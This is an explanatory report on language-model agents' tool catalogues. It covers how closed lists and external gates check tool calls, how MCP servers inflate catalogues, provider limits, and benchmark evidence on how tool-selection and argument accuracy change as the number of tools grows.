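# Tool-selection accuracy and the pressure to expand agent tool catalogues

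## What is an agent's tool catalogue, and why does it grow?

A language-model agent is software that lets a language model, such as GPT or Claude, work on a task by requesting actions. The model produces only text, so to look up an order or send an email, it writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary code then carries out the request and returns the result. Each kind of request the model can make is a *tool*, and together these tools make up the agent's *tool catalogue*.

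Anyone who wants to control an agent has a reason to prefer a catalogue of many small, precisely specified tools, because a separate program can then check each request before it is carried out. But many models choose tools and fill in their arguments less reliably when the list is long. Some developers therefore replace dozens of narrow tools with a few general ones, which are much harder to check. Others keep the narrow tools and give the model only part of the catalogue at a time. The drawbacks of each approach depend on what a tool is and what the check consists of.

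### Tools, tool calls and the loop

Take an online shop whose customer-support agent has three tools. `get_order` fetches the record of an order, `refund_order` pays money back to the customer, and `update_address` changes the address to which an order ships. The model knows of these tools only through their *definitions*, which are pieces of text that the developer sends along with the customer's message. In the format that developers will find in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, a definition has a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, and a schema. The schema is a machine-readable statement of which arguments the tool takes and what type each one must have. For `refund_order` the definition might look like this:

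```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Pay back part or all of the price of an order.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "description": "US dollars"}
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, describe a tool as a name, a description, a schema and an implementation, and stress that the model has no access to the implementation. If the code behind `refund_order` also cancelled the order, and the description left that out, the model could not find out before calling the tool.

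A *tool call* is a reply in which the model names a tool and gives values for its arguments. Suppose a customer writes that the mug in order 7731 arrived broken. The host software, which is the program the developer runs around the model, sends the model this message and the three tool definitions. The model replies with a call to `get_order` for order 7731. The host runs the function and sends back the record, which lists the mug's price as 40 dollars. The model then calls `refund_order` for order 7731 with an amount of 40. The host runs that function and returns a confirmation, and the model writes a reply to the customer. These two tool calls took three requests to the model, and a longer task repeats the process more times.

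The model never runs anything itself. Google tells developers in *Function calling with the Gemini API* that their application is responsible for executing the function. Microsoft tells customers who use OpenAI's models on Azure the same thing, and adds that this keeps the developer in control. But it does so only if the developer adds a step between the model's proposed call and its execution.

OpenAI inserts tool definitions into the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation. The definitions therefore count against the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the developer pays for them as input. Context and input are both measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the simplest arrangement, *full context*, the host places every definition in the model's context from the start, whether or not the task needs it.

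### The closed list and the gate

The obvious way to handle a model's tool calls is with code that runs only the tools it recognises. The shopping assistant in *Function calling using LLMs*, an article on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, compares the name in each call with names such as `get_product_details` and `clarify_request`, each of which leads to one action. OpenAI's sample code does the same for two functions, `get_weather` and `send_email`, and raises an error for any other name.

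A catalogue like this is a *closed list*: every permitted kind of action is a separate named tool with typed arguments, so the host can refuse anything that the list does not contain. The program that does the refusing is the *gate*. It sits outside the model and accepts or refuses each proposed call before it runs. The shop's gate would let a call through only if it passed all of these checks:

1. The name is on the list. A call to `delete_customer` fails here, whatever its arguments.
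2. The arguments fit the schema. A refund whose amount is the word "forty" fails, and so does one with an extra field that the schema does not define.
3. Any condition that the shop has attached to the tool holds. If the shop allows refunds of at most 100 dollars, a refund of 250 fails.

Checking the 100-dollar limit takes one comparison. Other conditions require looking at the shop's records, such as that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation, or that the refunds on an order do not exceed its price in total. Developers can easily forget the last condition. With only a limit per refund, three 90-dollar refunds on the same order would all pass.

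The argument check also misses any error that the schema allows. OpenAI gives the example of a function `toggle_light(on, off)`, which accepts a call that sets both values to true, and advises developers to design schemas that rule out such states. It also offers a "strict mode" that makes calls adhere to the schema as the model generates them, but a gate is still needed. Strict mode does not enforce the shop's refund limit, supports only part of the schema language, and is off by default in Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces for developers. OpenAI warns on that interface's reference page, *Create chat completion*, that the model may produce malformed output or invent parameters, and tells developers to validate the arguments in their own code before calling the function.

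Typed calls are easier to check than prose. If the agent wrote "Give her back most of what she paid, and do the same for the other order," a checker would have to work out how much "most" is, which order is "the other" one, and what "the same" covers. In practice, that would take a second language model, which would make errors of its own. In a typed call, the amount is a number in a known place, so the gate can be a few dozen lines of ordinary code that give the same answer every time. A manager can also read the list and see that the agent can at most read orders, pay back up to 100 dollars at a time and change addresses. The shop doesn't need a rule against each bad action, since a call to delete a customer fails simply because it isn't on the list.

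All of this assumes that the arguments are narrow as well. A tool whose single argument is a string of arbitrary program code also has a name and a schema, but confirming that the tool is on a gate's list gives very little information about what the call will do.

Even with narrow arguments, the gate cannot check whether a permitted call is the right one. If the customer has a second order, number 7713, and the model transposes two digits, a 40-dollar refund on order 7713 passes every check. A refund for someone who wanted a replacement mug also passes, as does a call to `update_address` for someone who only asked which address the shop had on file.

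The same gap exists between any schema and correct use. Anthropic's late-2025 post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* explains that a schema defines what is structurally valid but cannot express when to include an optional argument, which combinations make sense or what conventions a system follows. In the post's example, a tool that creates support tickets takes a due date as a string. "2024-11-06" and "Nov 6, 2024" are both strings, and the schema doesn't specify which format the ticketing system expects. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing incorrect arguments, especially among tools with similar names such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A gate would let many of these calls through. It would also miss the case, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from picking the wrong tool,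 where a model picks no tool although the right one was available, because there is no call to check.

So a gate limits how bad a mistake can be but does little to reduce how often the model makes one. With a closed list, that frequency depends on how well the model chooses from the list, so the list's length matters.

### Narrow tools multiply

The shop's three tools cover a small part of what its support staff do. They also deal with invoices, returns, vouchers, shipments and complaints, and someone needs to create, read, change, delete and search records of each kind. A company with 40 kinds of record and a separate tool for each of 5 operations on each kind has 40 × 5 = 200 tools. Adding another kind of record means five more tools, and adding another operation, such as exporting to a spreadsheet, means forty more.

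Developers also add tools so that the gate can control more exactly what the agent may do. A single `update_order` tool would cover everything from correcting a postcode to changing a price, and the gate would need complicated conditions to tell these apart. If the developer splits it into `update_address`, `change_delivery_date` and `cancel_order`, each tool can have its own types and limits. This kind of growth is at least deliberate. Somebody wrote each of the 200 tools for this agent and could, with some effort, test them together.

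### MCP servers add their lists together

Catalogues also grow without such an author, through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard by which a server offers tools to any compatible agent. Easterbrook and Payne's *Tool-space Interference*, a talk from Microsoft's research division, describes it as a way for developers to bundle their tools into a server that others can share. Popular agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot support MCP, so users can add tools while an agent is running.

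The loop stays almost the same. The agent's host connects to a server, receives the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools, and passes them to the model. When the model replies with a call, the host forwards it to the server, which runs it and returns the result. An agent connected to several servers has all of their tools. If the shop connects a server for the chat service Slack so that the support agent can alert the warehouse, the catalogue now contains the shop's three tools plus all of the Slack server's tools, most of which a support agent will never need.

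Anyone can publish an MCP server, and Wang and colleagues put the number of public ones above ten thousand. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports the fullest survey of what these servers contain, carried out in the summer of 2025. The researchers sampled servers from Smithery, a registry with more than 7,000 entries, and hand-picked popular ones from a second registry, Docker MCP Hub. They launched every server, dropped those that were empty or failed to start, and removed duplicates with identical features, which left 1,470 servers.

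The researchers inspected the servers with a program they wrote, MCP Interviewer, which records the tools each server lists and computes statistics such as their number and the depth of their schemas. It also has a language model, GPT-4.1, write a test plan that calls each tool at least once. Many of the most popular servers require a login, which interfered with the test calls but usually did not stop the program from reading the list of tools. The tool counts are therefore more reliable than the survey's findings on how the tools behave.

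Most of the servers list four tools or fewer. The largest lists 256, and the next ten list more than 100 each. Microsoft also identifies two popular servers that might be too large for some models. Playwright-MCP, which controls a web browser, has 29 tools, and the server of the code-hosting service GitHub has 91. The survey's chart of argument schemas covers 12,643 tools, an average of between eight and nine per server, which is about twice what a typical server has. The eleven largest servers make up less than 1% of all servers but hold at least 10% of the tools.

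The survey's figure of "four or fewer" counts tools per server, but an agent has the tools of every server its user has connected. Ten servers with four tools each give it 40. The survey did not measure how many servers people connect, and it did not weight servers by use. The popular servers that Microsoft names are far larger than the typical one. A working developer's catalogue is therefore probably a good deal longer than the typical server's, though we can't tell from the survey by how much.

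No one is in a position to design an agent's whole catalogue. Microsoft points out that an MCP server has no information about which model or agent is connecting to it and presents the same tools to all of them. The author of a server may keep its list to four tools, but the user's agent can still end up with a long list because it combines the tools from every server the user has connected.

The researchers counted the tools immediately after each server started, but servers may change their lists at any time, although only 226 of the 1,470 declare that they can. If the gate accepts whatever a server currently offers, the list isn't really closed, because someone outside the shop can add to it. To keep the list closed, a shop has to store its own copy of the approved names and schemas, and refuse new or altered tools until someone has reviewed them.

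Names cause a further problem because the gate's first check relies on each name referring to only one tool. Microsoft's researchers found name collisions between 775 tools across 1,470 servers. The most common name is `search`, which 32 servers use, followed by `get_user` with 11, and generic names such as `execute_query` are also in the top ten. The collisions show that many servers use the same obvious names, but the figure doesn't estimate how often a real agent encounters a collision, since nobody connects all 1,470 servers at once.

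When two connected servers have tools with the same name, the result depends on the software. MCP has no formal system of namespaces to keep each server's names separate. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents raises an error, while Claude Code puts a unique identifier in front of each name. If duplicate names reach the model's provider, it will reject the request, as Easterbrook and Payne note. Suppose the shop connects a courier company's server that also has an `update_address` tool. With prefixes, the tools become `shop_update_address` and `courier_update_address`, and the gate can apply the right condition to each. But the model still has to choose between two tools with almost the same name and purpose.

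### What a catalogue weighs in tokens

A catalogue can be measured by the number of tools or by the amount of text in their definitions. Anthropic gives an inventory for an agent connected to five servers that a software team might use: GitHub, Slack, and three services for tracking errors, monitoring systems and searching logs. The last column here comes from dividing Anthropic's figures.

| Server | Tools | Tokens (approx.) | Tokens per tool |
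|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 35 | 26,000 | 740 |
| Slack | 11 | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| Sentry | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Grafana | 5 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Splunk | 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 58 | 55,000 | 950 |

All of this text is in the model's context before the user types anything. It fills more than a quarter of a 200,000-token window, the size that Anthropic's illustration implies. The server for Jira, which software teams use to track tasks, would add another 17,000 tokens, and Anthropic has seen definitions take up 134,000 tokens before it optimised them.

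The inventory is one company's example in a post announcing a remedy, so it doesn't show what is typical. It lists 35 GitHub tools, while Microsoft counts 91. Microsoft mentions that GitHub offers subsets of its tools at other addresses, which may explain the difference. The table does show that the number of tokens is only loosely related to the number of tools, since Slack's 11 tools take up almost as many tokens as GitHub's 35.

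At Anthropic's average of 950 tokens per definition, the company with 200 narrow tools would need 190,000 tokens, nearly all of that window. The definition of `refund_order` above is much shorter, at a little over 100 tokens, and 200 tools of that size would fit into 20,000 to 30,000. But such short definitions leave out guidance on when and how to use a tool, and the model has no other source for it.

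### Providers' limits and advice

Providers publish a cap on the number of tools, above which a request fails, and advice about how many tools a model handles well. In 2025, Microsoft quoted OpenAI's limit of 128 tools and its recommendation to aim for fewer than 20 functions at any one time.

OpenAI's current guide, which covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, keeps the advice in a changed form. It recommends "fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn" and still calls this just a soft suggestion. The wording allows for tool search, which lets the model find and load further definitions while it works, and which OpenAI supports only from GPT-5.4 onwards. OpenAI's separate guide, *Tool search*, advises developers to group these deferred tools by subject and keep each group below 10 functions. Anthropic recommends its own version of tool search once an agent has 10 or more tools,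 or once the definitions exceed 10,000 tokens, and expects less benefit below that.

It is less clear whether the cap still applies. OpenAI's reference page for Chat Completions gives no maximum for the list of tools, although it states limits for several other fields. But a help page from Katalon, a software-testing company, updated in April 2026, describes an error that users get when they enable too many tools. The error message reports a list of 129 where the maximum is 128. It came through a Microsoft Azure software library, so the limit may apply to Azure's hosting and not to OpenAI's own service.

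Google Cloud's documentation gives two different limits on function declarations per request: 128 in the *Function calling reference* and 64 in the reference for its Node.js library. A developer who wants to send more than 64 tools should first test whether that works.

The shop's three tools are well within all of these limits. Anthropic's five servers have 58 tools in total, which is below even the lower cap but almost three times the number OpenAI suggests. Where a cap of 128 applies, the company with 200 narrow tools cannot send them all in one request. Neither can a user of the largest server in Microsoft's survey, which alone has twice as many tools as that cap allows.

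OpenAI gives accuracy as the reason for keeping the number of functions small. It offers no measurement to support the figure of 20, and tells developers to evaluate their own agents with different numbers of functions. Both the cap and the advice apply to the tool definitions sent in a request, which need not be the whole catalogue. An agent can have 200 tools on its gate's list and only 15 in the model's context, provided that something reliably picks the right 15.

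## How much accuracy is lost as the catalogue grows?

Several research groups have found that how much accuracy falls as the tool list grows depends mostly on the model. With several hundred tools in context, some open models from 2024 went from getting more than 90% of calls right to less than 25%. Stronger models lose much less accuracy, mainly in choosing the tool. In the one test that measures tool choice and argument filling separately at very large catalogue sizes, models that had chosen the right tool filled in its arguments about as well with 1,000 tools as with 500.

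### What counts as a correct call

Suppose the shop's support agent gets 100 messages that each need a single tool call. It names the correct tool for 80 of them, and for 72 of those 80 it also gets every argument right. Its *selection accuracy*, the share of messages for which it names the correct tool, is 80%. Its *argument accuracy* counts only the 80 messages for which it named the correct tool, so it is 72 out of 80, or 90%.

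Many benchmarks count an answer as correct only if both the tool and the arguments are right, which here would give a single figure of 72%. A program parses the model's output into a tool name and a set of arguments, then compares these with a reference answer. Papers usually call this *match on the parsed call* "AST accuracy", after the abstract syntax tree that a parser builds from code. Extra spaces don't affect the result, but output that the program cannot parse counts as wrong, even if a person could tell what the model meant.

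*Task success* is the share of tasks in which the agent achieved what the user wanted, however many calls it took. If a task needs three calls and the agent has an independent 72% chance of getting each one right, it succeeds 0.72³ ≈ 37% of the time. But no formula converts single-call accuracy into task success, because real calls aren't independent and an agent that calls the wrong tool can notice the problem from the result and try another.

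Measures that sound the same can differ between papers. *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for arguments, so a call with three of its four arguments right still scores above zero, while a strict measure scores it zero. To measure the effect of a longer tool list, researchers have to give the same model the same requests with shorter and longer lists. A model's scores of 94% on one benchmark and 55% on another don't show that effect.

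### Models from 2024

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati and colleagues, 2025), a study from IBM, tested the effect of catalogue size with 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark. One request asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5. The researchers placed the function that answers each request among *distractor tools*, which the task does not need, drawn at random from the benchmark's other functions. They added distractors until the list reached one of five lengths, from 8,192 to 120,000 tokens. The lists at these lengths held an average of 49, 102, 207, 417 and 741 tools. The researchers also moved the correct tool to five positions, from one tenth to nine tenths of the way down the list. They scored each answer by parsing the function call and checking whether it matched the correct one.

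The table shows scores for four of the models on the benchmark's "simple" set. The last column gives each model's lowest and highest scores at the longest length as the correct tool's position changed.

| Model | Best score | Worst score | Range at 741 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.74–0.83 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.14–0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.19–0.32 |
| Mistral-large | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.28–0.53 |

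The four models' best scores are nearly the same. With longer lists, however, Llama-3.1-70B missed more than two thirds of its calls, while GPT-4o missed about a fifth. A developer who tested the models only with short lists would not have seen this difference. Kate and colleagues found that scores fell at the two longest lengths, 417 and 741 tools, for every model on every set, except for GPT-4o on the set of user-contributed requests.

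The paper's figures are inconsistent, so the exact numbers need some care. It gives GPT-4o's drop on the simple set as 12.88%, but going from 0.94 to 0.76 is a loss of 18 points, or 19% of the starting score. For Llama-3.1-70B it gives 69.61%, but the best and worst scores imply a loss of 71 points, or 76%. The tables also disagree with each other. GPT-4o's lowest score at 741 tools is 0.74, below the 0.76 given as its worst at any length, and the mismatch for QwQ-32B is much larger. In one table, Mistral-large never scores below 0.28 at the longest length, although the paper reports that its answers collapsed altogether at that length.

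One likely explanation is that most of the "worst" scores cover only a single position. For every model except GPT-4o, they are identical to the scores in another table that covers only lists with the correct tool near the top. The comparison with GPT-4o is also slightly uneven, because the researchers had the budget to run it at only three lengths and three positions. The main contrast still holds, since GPT-4o stays above 0.7 in every version of the simple-set figures and Llama-3.1-70B falls to about a third or less.

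The kind of error changed as the lists grew. With short lists, models mostly made subtle mistakes, such as passing a wrong value to the right function. With long lists, the weaker models often failed to produce a valid call, while the better ones got the format right but chose the wrong function or arguments. Mistral-large answered the triangle question with the correct area in prose, without calling a tool. In another case it named a function `prime_factors` instead of `get_prime_factors`, the only one of the two errors that a gate would have caught.

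Some of the measured decline may come from the test itself. Kate and colleagues removed duplicate functions by name only, so two functions with different names and the same purpose could both end up in the list. A model that picked the "distractor" would then be marked wrong for a reasonable choice. Such overlap becomes more likely as the list grows. It can hardly explain why Llama-3.1-70B lost so much more accuracy than GPT-4o on the same requests, but it may account for part of GPT-4o's smaller loss.

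The definitions in this test are also short, at about 160 tokens each. Definitions in Anthropic's inventory of five servers average 950 tokens, so only about 126 tools of that size would fit in 120,000 tokens. Because the number of tools and the number of tokens grew together in the experiment, we can't tell which of them reduced accuracy. If it was the tokens, a real catalogue would have the same problem with far fewer tools.

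Nearly all of these models date from 2024, and developers have since moved on to better ones. The result is now mainly useful as history. Much of the advice to keep tool lists short comes from it, and it illustrates how badly a model can fail when it can't use all of its advertised context window.

### Long tasks with 315 tools

A single call about a triangle is also very different from what agents do at work. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 47 longer tasks in simulated applications such as chat, shopping, flights and stocks, with 315 tools on 15 MCP servers. Many of the tools depend on each other. For example, sending a chat message may first require looking up the recipient's ID and lifting a block on the contact. The hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools and more than 60 calls. The instructions never name a tool, and some calls fail at random,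 as they would on a real network.

The benchmark scores the state in which the agent leaves the applications, so it doesn't matter which calls the agent made along the way. Let *T* be the number of entries in the applications' data that have to change, *M* the number of those that the agent changed correctly, and *M*_b the number of entries it changed that it should have left alone. Then:

- completion rate = *M* / *T*
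- misbehaving rate = *M*_b / *T*

A task counts as a success only if the completion rate is 1 and the misbehaving rate is 0. Suppose the user wants to buy three items, and the cart still holds a banana from an earlier session. An agent that adds the three items and checks out also buys the banana, so it fails. This standard is much stricter than matching one parsed call, and it covers harm that the other measures don't.

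With every definition in context, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 26 of the 47 tasks (55.31%). Gemini 3 Pro reached 44.67%, Claude Opus 4 41.84%, DeepSeek-V3 19.86% and GPT-4o 14.89%. Three human volunteers, all experienced with such agents, averaged 93.61%. They had the same instructions and documentation as the models, typed their tool calls into a terminal, and got one attempt at each task.

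The length of the list may explain only part of the gap between 55% and 94%. The researchers also ran four models on the same tasks with anything from no distractors to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once there were more than 300 candidate tools, but Li and colleagues write that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 have "largely mitigated" the problem. With 47 tasks, each task is worth about two percentage points, so a loss of a few points could easily go unnoticed. Still, if Gemini 3 Flash does about as well with all the distractors as with none, most of its failures have some cause other than the length of the list.

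Several such causes appear in the agents' records. Models often assumed without checking that an application was in a clean state, as with the banana. Others gave up after an error they could have worked around. GPT-5.1 did this so often that it averaged fewer than three successful calls per task, where the volunteers needed about ten, and it finished only 19.14% of the tasks. Shortening its tool list would probably not have helped much. Replacing the full list with search results lowered the scores of Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.

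The models also rarely made calls that a gate could reject by checking names and schemas. Li and colleagues counted the calls that named a nonexistent tool or broke a schema. GPT-4o made 0.02 of these per task and Claude Opus 4 made none, despite having more than 300 tools in context. Only Llama-3.1-8B made many, at more than six per task. So a stronger model's errors on a long list are mostly well-formed calls to real tools, plus calls it should have made but didn't.

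The 315 tool definitions are short, though. They take up about 30,000 tokens, or 95 per tool, which is a tenth of the average in Anthropic's inventory. The benchmark therefore shows that two models can handle many briefly described tools, but not that they could handle 300 tools documented at the length that real servers use.

### Choosing the tool and filling it in

Task success can't tell a developer whether a long list makes models choose worse or fill in arguments worse. Ghoshal and colleagues, who work at Oracle, measured the two separately. They took 121 test requests from a dataset called ToolACE and ran them with progressively larger catalogues. These are the scores before the researchers applied their own method for improving them:

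| Model | Tools | Selection | Arguments | Whole call correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 536 | 63.8% | 87.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,036 | 61.1% | 86.7% | 58.2% |
| o3-mini | 536 | 70.8% | 85.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 1,036 | 58.9% | 85.0% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 | 536 | 73.0% | 84.8% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5 | 1,036 | 67.7% | 87.4% | 62.4% |

Adding 500 tools lowered the models' selection accuracy by between 3 and 12 points. Argument accuracy barely changed, and for GPT-5 it rose. That rise could occur even if a longer list doesn't help GPT-5 with arguments, because argument accuracy covers only the requests for which the model found the right tool. If the confusing requests drop out of that group, the remaining ones will be easier on average.

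GPT-5's 5.4-point loss amounts to six or seven of the 121 requests, so its size is uncertain, although the results are averages over several runs. The table also starts at 536 tools. With that many, GPT-5 already gets more than a quarter of the selections wrong, and the table doesn't show how many of those it would have got right with 20 tools.

In *MCP-Flow*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected tools from more than a thousand real MCP servers and tested models on lists of 10 and 100 candidates. These sizes are at the lower end of the range, closer to what most developers have. They report the 10-tool scores separately for three groups of requests, so the first and third score columns below are averages over those groups.

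| Model | Selection, 10 tools | Selection, 100 tools | Parsed call, 10 tools | Parsed call, 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0% | 72.3% | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9% | 39.8% | 33.1% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet each lost about 12 points of selection accuracy between 10 and 100 tools, but only 3 to 5 points of accuracy on the whole call, which includes the arguments. In most of the calls that went to the wrong tool in the longer list, the model would apparently have got an argument wrong anyway. A developer who looks only at selection accuracy would overestimate how many working calls are lost by adding the extra 90 tools.

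The 12-point figure may be too high. Human annotators confirmed that the reference answer was the best choice for at least 96% of a sample of requests, but they compared it with only 10 candidates. Many of the 100 tools from public servers do similar things, so in that larger set another tool is more likely to have worked just as well.

Even with a catalogue of moderate length, models can make more mistakes in filling in a tool's arguments than in choosing the tool. Ghoshal and colleagues also tested models on a synthetic catalogue of 124 business tools with up to 12 parameters each. GPT-5 chose the right tool about 94% of the time, but only 69% to 72% of its calls were entirely correct. GPT-4o mini chose the right tool about 86% of the time, and fewer than half of its calls were entirely correct. If the shop had this catalogue, removing tools would at best fix the roughly 6% of requests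 for which GPT-5 chose the wrong tool. Making the arguments clearer would help the shop more.

A short list of tools doesn't guarantee good results either. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 1,000 tasks on real MCP servers, with only 10 to 25 tools visible for each task. Three to seven of those tools were necessary, and the rest included five to ten distractors. The benchmark doesn't vary the size of the catalogue, so it can't show the effect of a longer list, but it gives an idea of what goes wrong at roughly the size OpenAI recommends. An agent passes a task if its final answer contains at least 75% of the required facts, with half credit for a fact it partly covers. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62.3% of the tasks, GPT-5 44.5% and GPT-4o 7.2%.

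A language model then sorted each failed task by its main cause, agreeing with the majority of human annotators 78% of the time. Averaged over 13 models, the failures broke down like this:

| Cause | Share of failed tasks |
|---|---|
| Called no tools | 36.0% |
| Wrong arguments | 14.2% |
| Left out necessary calls | 6.5% |
| Finished only part of the task | 25.8% |
| Skipped steps or misunderstood the task | 4.5% |
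| Poor final answer despite correct calls | 8.5% |
| Faulty reasoning | 4.5% |

The first three rows are the paper's "tool usage errors", which total 56.7%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the share is 47.5%, which means these errors caused it to fail about 18% of all its tasks. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o is about 61%.

Oddly, the table has no row for choosing the wrong tool. Elsewhere in the paper, Bandi and colleagues describe an agent that looked for advertising data in the wrong place and never tried the Notion server that held it. They call this incorrect tool selection and say it is the most common tool usage error, which doesn't fit their own breakdown. The boundary between the categories is at least blurry. But if more than a third of failures really come from calling no tool, measuring selection accuracy on single calls misses the most common way agents fail at tool use.

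### Newer models

The newest models in these tests came out in late 2025, so current ones should do better. Among small models, however, newer versions still lose accuracy as the list grows. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), a paper on pruning tool lists automatically, reports a test with synthetic distractors in which all tools were in context. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 0.677 with 15 tools to 0.508 with 120. The more recent Qwen3.5-9B fell from 0.446 to 0.345 as the list grew to as many as 240 tools. Each lost almost a quarter of its starting accuracy. Developers who choose models of this size to save money or to run them on their own machines still have good reason to keep the list short.

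*Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested a somewhat larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, with all tool definitions in context. The model completed 9 of 10 tasks with 42 tools and 9 of 10 with 200. With only ten tasks, that score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, so the test would probably have missed all but a very large drop. The increase in tokens and time is clearer. The average task used 87,000 tokens with 42 tools and 164,000 with 200, and took more than twice as long. With 2,000 tools, the definitions no longer fitted into the model's context and it completed no tasks, a failure that better judgement in choosing tools could not have prevented.

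*TRACER* (2026) offers indirect evidence for the stronger commercial models. In its test, the model sees the correct history of a task up to some step and must choose the next tool. On the main benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 4.7 points higher with 5 tools chosen by a selection program than with all 128. Grok-4 scored 0.3 points lower, which is well within the noise. On a benchmark of banking tasks, both models did better with the full list than with any of the selections. These differences don't isolate the effect of length, because they combine the benefit of a shorter list with the harm from sometimes leaving out the right tool. But if having 128 tools had greatly reduced these models' accuracy, cutting the list to 5 should have produced larger and more consistent gains.

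The evidence therefore suggests that strong recent models lose no more than a few points of accuracy with tool lists in the low hundreds, but it is thin and mostly indirect. GPT-5.4 is the newest OpenAI model that any of these papers names in a comparison of list sizes. A developer would have to test how GPT-6 Astra performs with several hundred fully documented tools.

### Similar tools and unrelated ones

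The number of tools is a crude measure of difficulty, because a distractor only does harm if the model might plausibly choose it. When a user asks for the area of a triangle, a flight-booking function takes up space in the context, but the model is unlikely to choose it. Most of the randomly chosen distractors in *LongFuncEval* were probably just as irrelevant.

*ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) sorts the more troublesome distractors into types. Its catalogue of 100 synthetic tools includes near-duplicates, such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`, and tools that fit the subject but do the wrong thing, such as `create_event` when the user wants to change an existing event. Other tools are right but premature, such as `update_event` before the agent has looked up the event's ID. The catalogue also has tools from unrelated areas, such as finance and payments, which are closest to random distractors.

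To measure how much worse similar distractors are than random ones, researchers have to keep the list the same length and change only its contents. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to call tools, sets out such a comparison. The original lists have about five tools on average, of which one or two are correct. The researchers keep the correct tools and fill each list up to a chosen size from a pool of 1,568 tools, either at random or with the tools that most resemble the correct ones. This separates the effect of similarity from that of length. It also worsens an existing scoring problem, because the more closely a distractor resembles the correct tool, the more likely it is to be an acceptable answer that is counted as an error.

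Real catalogues contain both kinds, in proportions that depend on how they grew. When the shop connects a Slack server, it adds tools that have little to do with refunds, and a strong model will probably ignore them, though they still use some tokens. When the shop splits `update_order` into ten narrower tools, or connects a courier's server with its own `update_address`, every new tool competes with one the agent already needs. Ten such additions may well reduce accuracy more than a hundred unrelated ones, so tests with random distractors probably underestimate the accuracy lost in a catalogue of finely divided tools.

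A gate is also more likely to catch a call to an unrelated tool than a call to a similar one. If the agent responds to a refund request by calling a Slack tool, the call will often lack a required argument, such as a channel name, but a call to the wrong one of the two `update_address` tools will usually fit the schema.

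## Why do models pick the wrong tool or fill it in wrongly?

Having too many tools causes several problems that usually occur together. A longer list gives the model more text to read and puts some tools far from the user's request. It also tends to include tools that resemble each other and descriptions that nobody checked. Errors in arguments have mostly separate causes, since a model can choose the right tool out of ten and still send it a badly formatted date. Shortening the list will therefore fix only some of these problems.

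### More text in the context

Kate and colleagues, who tested models on lists of up to 741 tools, also ran two tests that lengthened the context without adding tools. In the first, the model answered a question about the output of a travel-booking service, such as what cleanliness rating a particular hire car had. The output ranged from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens. GPT-4o scored 0.69 at best and 0.64 at worst, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 0.74 to 0.35 and Mistral-large from 0.72 to 0.06. GPT-4o had also coped best with long tool lists, so part of the accuracy that models lose on those lists probably comes from a general difficulty with long inputs. But the longer outputs contained more records, which also gave the model more wrong records to confuse with the right one.

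The second test used long conversations. A user might mention where their office is, discuss other things, and then ask for the weather at the office, which required the model to produce a correct weather call. Llama-3.1-70B did this 96% of the time in conversations of 10,000 tokens and 99% of the time at 80,000. When the needed fact came from an earlier tool result, in the structured format that programs exchange, its accuracy was only 38%, and it dropped to 19% in the longest conversations. Some smaller models were better with structured facts than with prose. ToolACE-8B was far better with them in short conversations, but its accuracy fell from 91% to 29% as the conversations grew longer.

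A long context doesn't always cause errors, and the kind of text matters. Llama-3.1-70B found one sentence in 80,000 tokens of conversation almost every time, but it missed most calls when it had to find one tool definition among 741. A tool catalogue may be an especially hard kind of long text because its hundreds of entries share the same format.

A catalogue with fewer tools can contain more text. The 58 tools in Anthropic's inventory, at about 950 tokens each, take up nearly twice as much context as the 315 in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, at about 95 each. If models fail because of the amount of text, Anthropic's 58 tools should be harder to handle, and if they fail because of the number of alternatives, the 315 should be. Researchers could find out which by giving a model the same tools with long and short definitions.

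Tool results also add text. They added little in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, where Gemini 3 Flash received an average of 1,750 tokens of results per task, against 30,000 tokens of definitions. Real servers can return much more. Of the 1,312 tools that Microsoft's researchers successfully called, the median tool returned 98 tokens, but 16 returned more than 128,000, which is more text than most catalogues contain.

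### The position of the correct tool

In the test with 741 tools, ToolACE-8B's score on the simple requests ranged from 0.28 to 0.71 and BitAgent-8B's from 0.12 to 0.57, depending only on where the correct tool was in the list. Both models, like Llama-3.1-70B, tended to do better when it came late in the list. Granite-3.1-8B did worst when the correct tool was in the middle. GPT-4o's scores varied by only nine points.

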